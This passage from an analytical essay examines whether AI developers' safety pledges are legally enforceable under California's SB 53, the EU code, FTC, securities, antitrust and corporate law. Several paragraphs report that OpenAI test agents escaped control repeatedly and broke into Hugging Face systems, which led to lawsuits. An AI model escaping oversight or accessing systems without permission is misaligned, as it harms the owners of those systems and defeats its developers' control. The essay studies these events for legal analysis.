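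The separation matters for promises such as Anthropic's regular risk reports. If Anthropic's scaling policy were its legal framework, a late report could be a violation, but as things stand it would mainly embarrass the company.

SB 53 would not have preserved Anthropic's promise to pause even if the company had used its scaling policy as the framework the law requires. The law lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason, and Anthropic did both in February 2026. The law does partly cover Anthropic's risk reports, because its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to statements outside the framework.

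### What signing the EU code changes

Signing the Code of Practice mainly changes how the European Commission checks that a developer of the most capable models complies with the EU AI Act. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, while other developers have to show by different means that they meet the Act's safety duties. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

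Under that chapter, a company writes a safety framework and commits to following it. Breaking a promise in the framework doesn't automatically break the law, but the Commission could use the breach as evidence that the company had failed to control its risks. A very thin framework is also harder to defend than in California, because the code specifies what the company must analyse and how it should justify accepting a risk.

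The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission does not appear to have fined any of them over a safety framework yet.

### When is a pledge deceptive?

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

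Materiality is the difficult part to prove for many safety pledges. A parent may well choose a chatbot because its maker promises protections for children, but it is less clear that anyone subscribes because the company promised to secure its research models against theft.

It also matters whether the company described what it does now or what it will do later. The statement "We monitor all our test models" is false if the company doesn't. A promise to monitor them is deceptive if the company never intended to keep it, or if it keeps advertising the promise after abandoning it. A company that openly withdraws a pledge before departing from it is much harder to accuse of deception, although some customers may have relied on the pledge.

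The FTC has enforced voluntary promises before, mainly about privacy. In 2012 it finalised an order against Facebook over misleading privacy claims, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. Fines typically follow the violation of an earlier order, because Section 5 generally doesn't allow them for a first deception. In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case over a frontier safety framework.

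#### California's case against OpenAI

The states have gone further. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September. At the time, his office said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

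The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public. According to the state, OpenAI gave assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that it has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

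This is close to the accusation that SB 53 was written to address, yet the complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its nuisance law instead. These older laws have some advantages for the state. Under the Unfair Competition Law, prosecutors can rely on any public statement that was likely to deceive people, including blog posts and marketing, without showing that it belonged to a legal framework. The penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but 400 violations would equal SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. The state also wants a court to make OpenAI give up profits and change its conduct, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

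OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major lab faces. That may be a fair complaint about the state's priorities, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's statements were true. If the court finds the statements misleading, other developers will have to check that their descriptions of testing match what their engineers do.

#### Florida's case

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, partly under the state's deceptive practices law. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and its assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. The state argues that the product is unreliable and has contributed to suicides and mass shootings. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

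A specific number is a better basis for a deception claim than "core to our mission", which no fact would clearly disprove. The news site Tokenfeed reports that Florida also alleges that OpenAI gave safety work 1 to 2% of its computing power instead of the 20% it had promised. Even if the state can prove those figures, it would still have to show that the promise mattered to Floridians who used ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers probably relied on the promise most, but consumer law doesn't protect them as employees.

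### What investors can sue over

Securities law protects people who buy shares. A statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the overall picture of the company. Courts call a claim puffery if it is so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. "We take safety seriously" is normally puffery, but "We tested this model for biological risks before release" is a statement of fact, and it could be material if a failure to test might lead to lawsuits or a ban.

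A lawsuit against the mining company Massey Energy is a useful precedent. Massey had told investors that safety was a priority and published favourable injury rates. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, investors sued, arguing that it had systematically violated safety rules. A federal court let the case go ahead in 2012, and it ended in a $265 million settlement. But in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a suit over a health insurer's general statements about integrity and compliance. Publishing test results therefore carries more legal risk for an AI company than publishing a page of principles.

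Investors can more easily sue over a company's claim that it follows its safety policy if the claim appears in a prospectus rather than a blog post. For most public statements, investors must prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. They don't need to prove this if a prospectus for new shares contains a material falsehood, and the usual legal protection for forecasts doesn't apply to a company's first public offering.

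In an amended filing nine days before it went public on 19 November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the passage as evidence of how dangerous the technology is. But an investor who bought shares after that warning would find it hard to argue that Anthropic had hidden the danger.

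A risk warning doesn't protect a company if it describes something that has already happened as hypothetical. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook on that basis over its warnings about the misuse of user data. An AI developer should therefore check whether its safeguards have already failed before warning that they "may fail".

Investors could also sue because a company kept its pledge. Delaying a dangerous model can cost billions in revenue, so a company that plays down this risk when it sells shares may mislead investors. This gives listed companies a reason to describe their pledges accurately, but also to make them conditional. No investor appears to have won a case about a frontier safety pledge.

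### Private suits and contracts

On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which bans knowingly accessing other people's systems without permission. As Bot Mutiny describes the case, it doesn't depend on SB 53 or on any pledge.

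LASST also cites a California law, new in 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. This law could help future plaintiffs more than SB 53, whose penalties only the attorney general can seek. But LASST may still have to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and OpenAI says it learned of the attack days afterward, from Hugging Face.

Private plaintiffs must show a loss of their own to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief officials and the public about the incident. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. LASST wants an injunction against unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

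Other plaintiffs have asked for much more. Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in November 2026, arguing that the companies have no realistic plan to control their models. Hawaii resident Tamlyn Hunt asked a federal court to ban OpenAI's products from the state. The legal news service MLex files his case under "litigation over safety commitments". Courts are usually reluctant to stop a whole line of business over risks that haven't materialised, although the break-ins of 2026 make the danger less speculative.

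A public pledge rarely creates a contract, because the people who read it give nothing in return. American courts sometimes enforce a promise anyway if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. A researcher who turned down another job because of a company's safety pledge might sue on that basis, but would struggle to show how much money the broken promise cost them.

Customers are better protected if the promise is in their contract. If Microsoft included the NIST attestation it promised in 2023, a customer who received a false one could seek damages or perhaps end the contract. Other people couldn't, and they might never see the wording. The federal government has unusually strong remedies as a customer. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly lies to get paid can owe three times the government's losses, and an insider can sue on the government's behalf and keep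 a share of the money recovered. A company that lied about its safety testing in a government contract could therefore be sued by one of its own engineers.

### Can a company's structure enforce its promises?

Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and the public purpose in its charter. The directors have a lot of discretion, so a court would probably accept their informed decision to release a risky model if they had no personal conflict of interest.

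The public can't sue to enforce this duty. Shareholders can, but only if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares would have met the $2 million threshold, so going public made such a suit possible for far more investors. But these investors own part of the company, and many will care more about its profits than about whether it keeps its pledges.

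Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company could choose a majority of its board. If the trustees thought executives were ignoring the scaling policy, they could respond without a lawsuit by using those appointments to change who supervises the executives. But outsiders can't force the trustees to act, and under the original arrangement, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

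OpenAI's promises about its structure have more legal force because it made them to officials who supervise charities. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its 2025 restructuring. California's attorney general announced in October 2025 that his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). Under the terms, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the business, and directors may consider only the mission, not profits, when deciding safety and security questions. Delaware's attorney general announced that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

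This is a stronger check than anything in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but it depends on the independence of the people who use it. The critical website *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) found that only two of the foundation's 11 directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, did not also sit on the board of the business. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was appointed on 9 September 2026, which met a requirement to add a director within a year about six weeks before the deadline. The website concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not their intent.

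Its criticism of the overlap is fair, since the same people have to pursue the mission in one role and answer to investors in the other. But it is odd to criticize a company for meeting a deadline six weeks early. The attorneys general agreed to a minimum that left most directors on both boards, so they deserve part of the criticism.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Some safety pledges make sense only if competitors make them too. But section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting production, as illegal without considering their benefits. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A promise by several developers to delay their best models could look like a limit on production. Courts would usually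 judge a shared testing standard more leniently, by weighing its harms and benefits.

A good motive does not by itself make an agreement to limit competition lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers that agreed to stop racing each other for the sake of safety would be making much the same argument.

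Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, claiming that the company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The subscribers must prove that the companies agreed with each other, and similar public statements don't prove that. A company may decide on its own to slow down, even if it hopes others will follow. If the subscribers won, they could collect three times their losses, though it would be hard to calculate what someone lost by getting a better chatbot a few weeks late.

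Even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers nervous. According to the same report, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Their positions are compatible because companies can share many testing methods without a waiver, but agreeing on a joint pause would carry a real risk. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most antitrust experts who answered the group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

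The opponents have a point, because companies could use safety talks to discuss prices or keep out smaller rivals. Guidance would reduce the uncertainty without removing anyone's right to sue. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, but its answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs. The Defense Production Act offers firmer protection by giving a defence to companies that take part in a voluntary agreement the government sponsors under that law. The president's signature on the Joint Commitment doesn't provide this defence by itself. The accord's promises about controls and audits carry little antitrust risk anyway, because they don't limit what anyone may build or sell.

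### Does liability make companies promise less?

If a company can be punished for breaking a pledge, it has a reason to make fewer of them. In the small model of pledges described earlier, this is useful when it keeps a careless company from pledging, but harmful when careful companies stop pledging because they might break a pledge by accident.

The model can also show how large a penalty would have this effect. Suppose a careful company gains 100 from a pledge and spends 40 keeping it, for a net gain of 60. It still has a 10% chance of breaking the pledge by accident, and outsiders catch 30% of breaches. Its expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of the full amount, so it will pledge as long as the penalty is below 60 ÷ 0.03 = 2,000. A careless company that plans to break its pledge won't make one if the penalty exceeds 100 ÷ 0.3, or about 333. If the penalty is between 333 and 2,000, only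 the careful company pledges. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that liability does the most damage when penalties are very high and honest mistakes are common. SB 53's good-faith exception helps with mistaken statements, but it doesn't excuse a company that accidentally fails to follow its framework.

Anthropic and OpenAI both kept their voluntary frameworks when SB 53 took effect. The law seems to have affected where they put their promises more than whether they made them. Anthropic's compliance framework is still the best evidence that liability weakens promises.

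Fear of SB 53 is a poor explanation for why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, even though it did so less than two months after the law took effect. The promise was never in the company's compliance framework, and Karnofsky gave other reasons for the change. Developers made new promises later in 2026 despite the growing legal risk. OpenAI announced its 30-minute alert procedure in August, after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic gave METR employee-like access in October.

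That August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It may have done so partly to repair its reputation, or to make competitors bear the same costs.

Liability may discourage companies from being candid about risks more than it discourages them from making promises. The nonprofits suing five developers rely heavily on what the companies and their leaders have said about the dangers of AI, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". California's complaint uses OpenAI's own count of its loss-of-control incidents. A cautious lawyer could conclude from both cases that a company should write down less about its risks. Securities law encourages disclosure, since a listed company that hides a serious danger may have to compensate its shareholders. But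 SB 53's reporting duty covers only the most serious incidents, so a company can more easily keep lesser incidents and early warnings to itself. Outsiders often need that information to tell whether the company's safeguards work.
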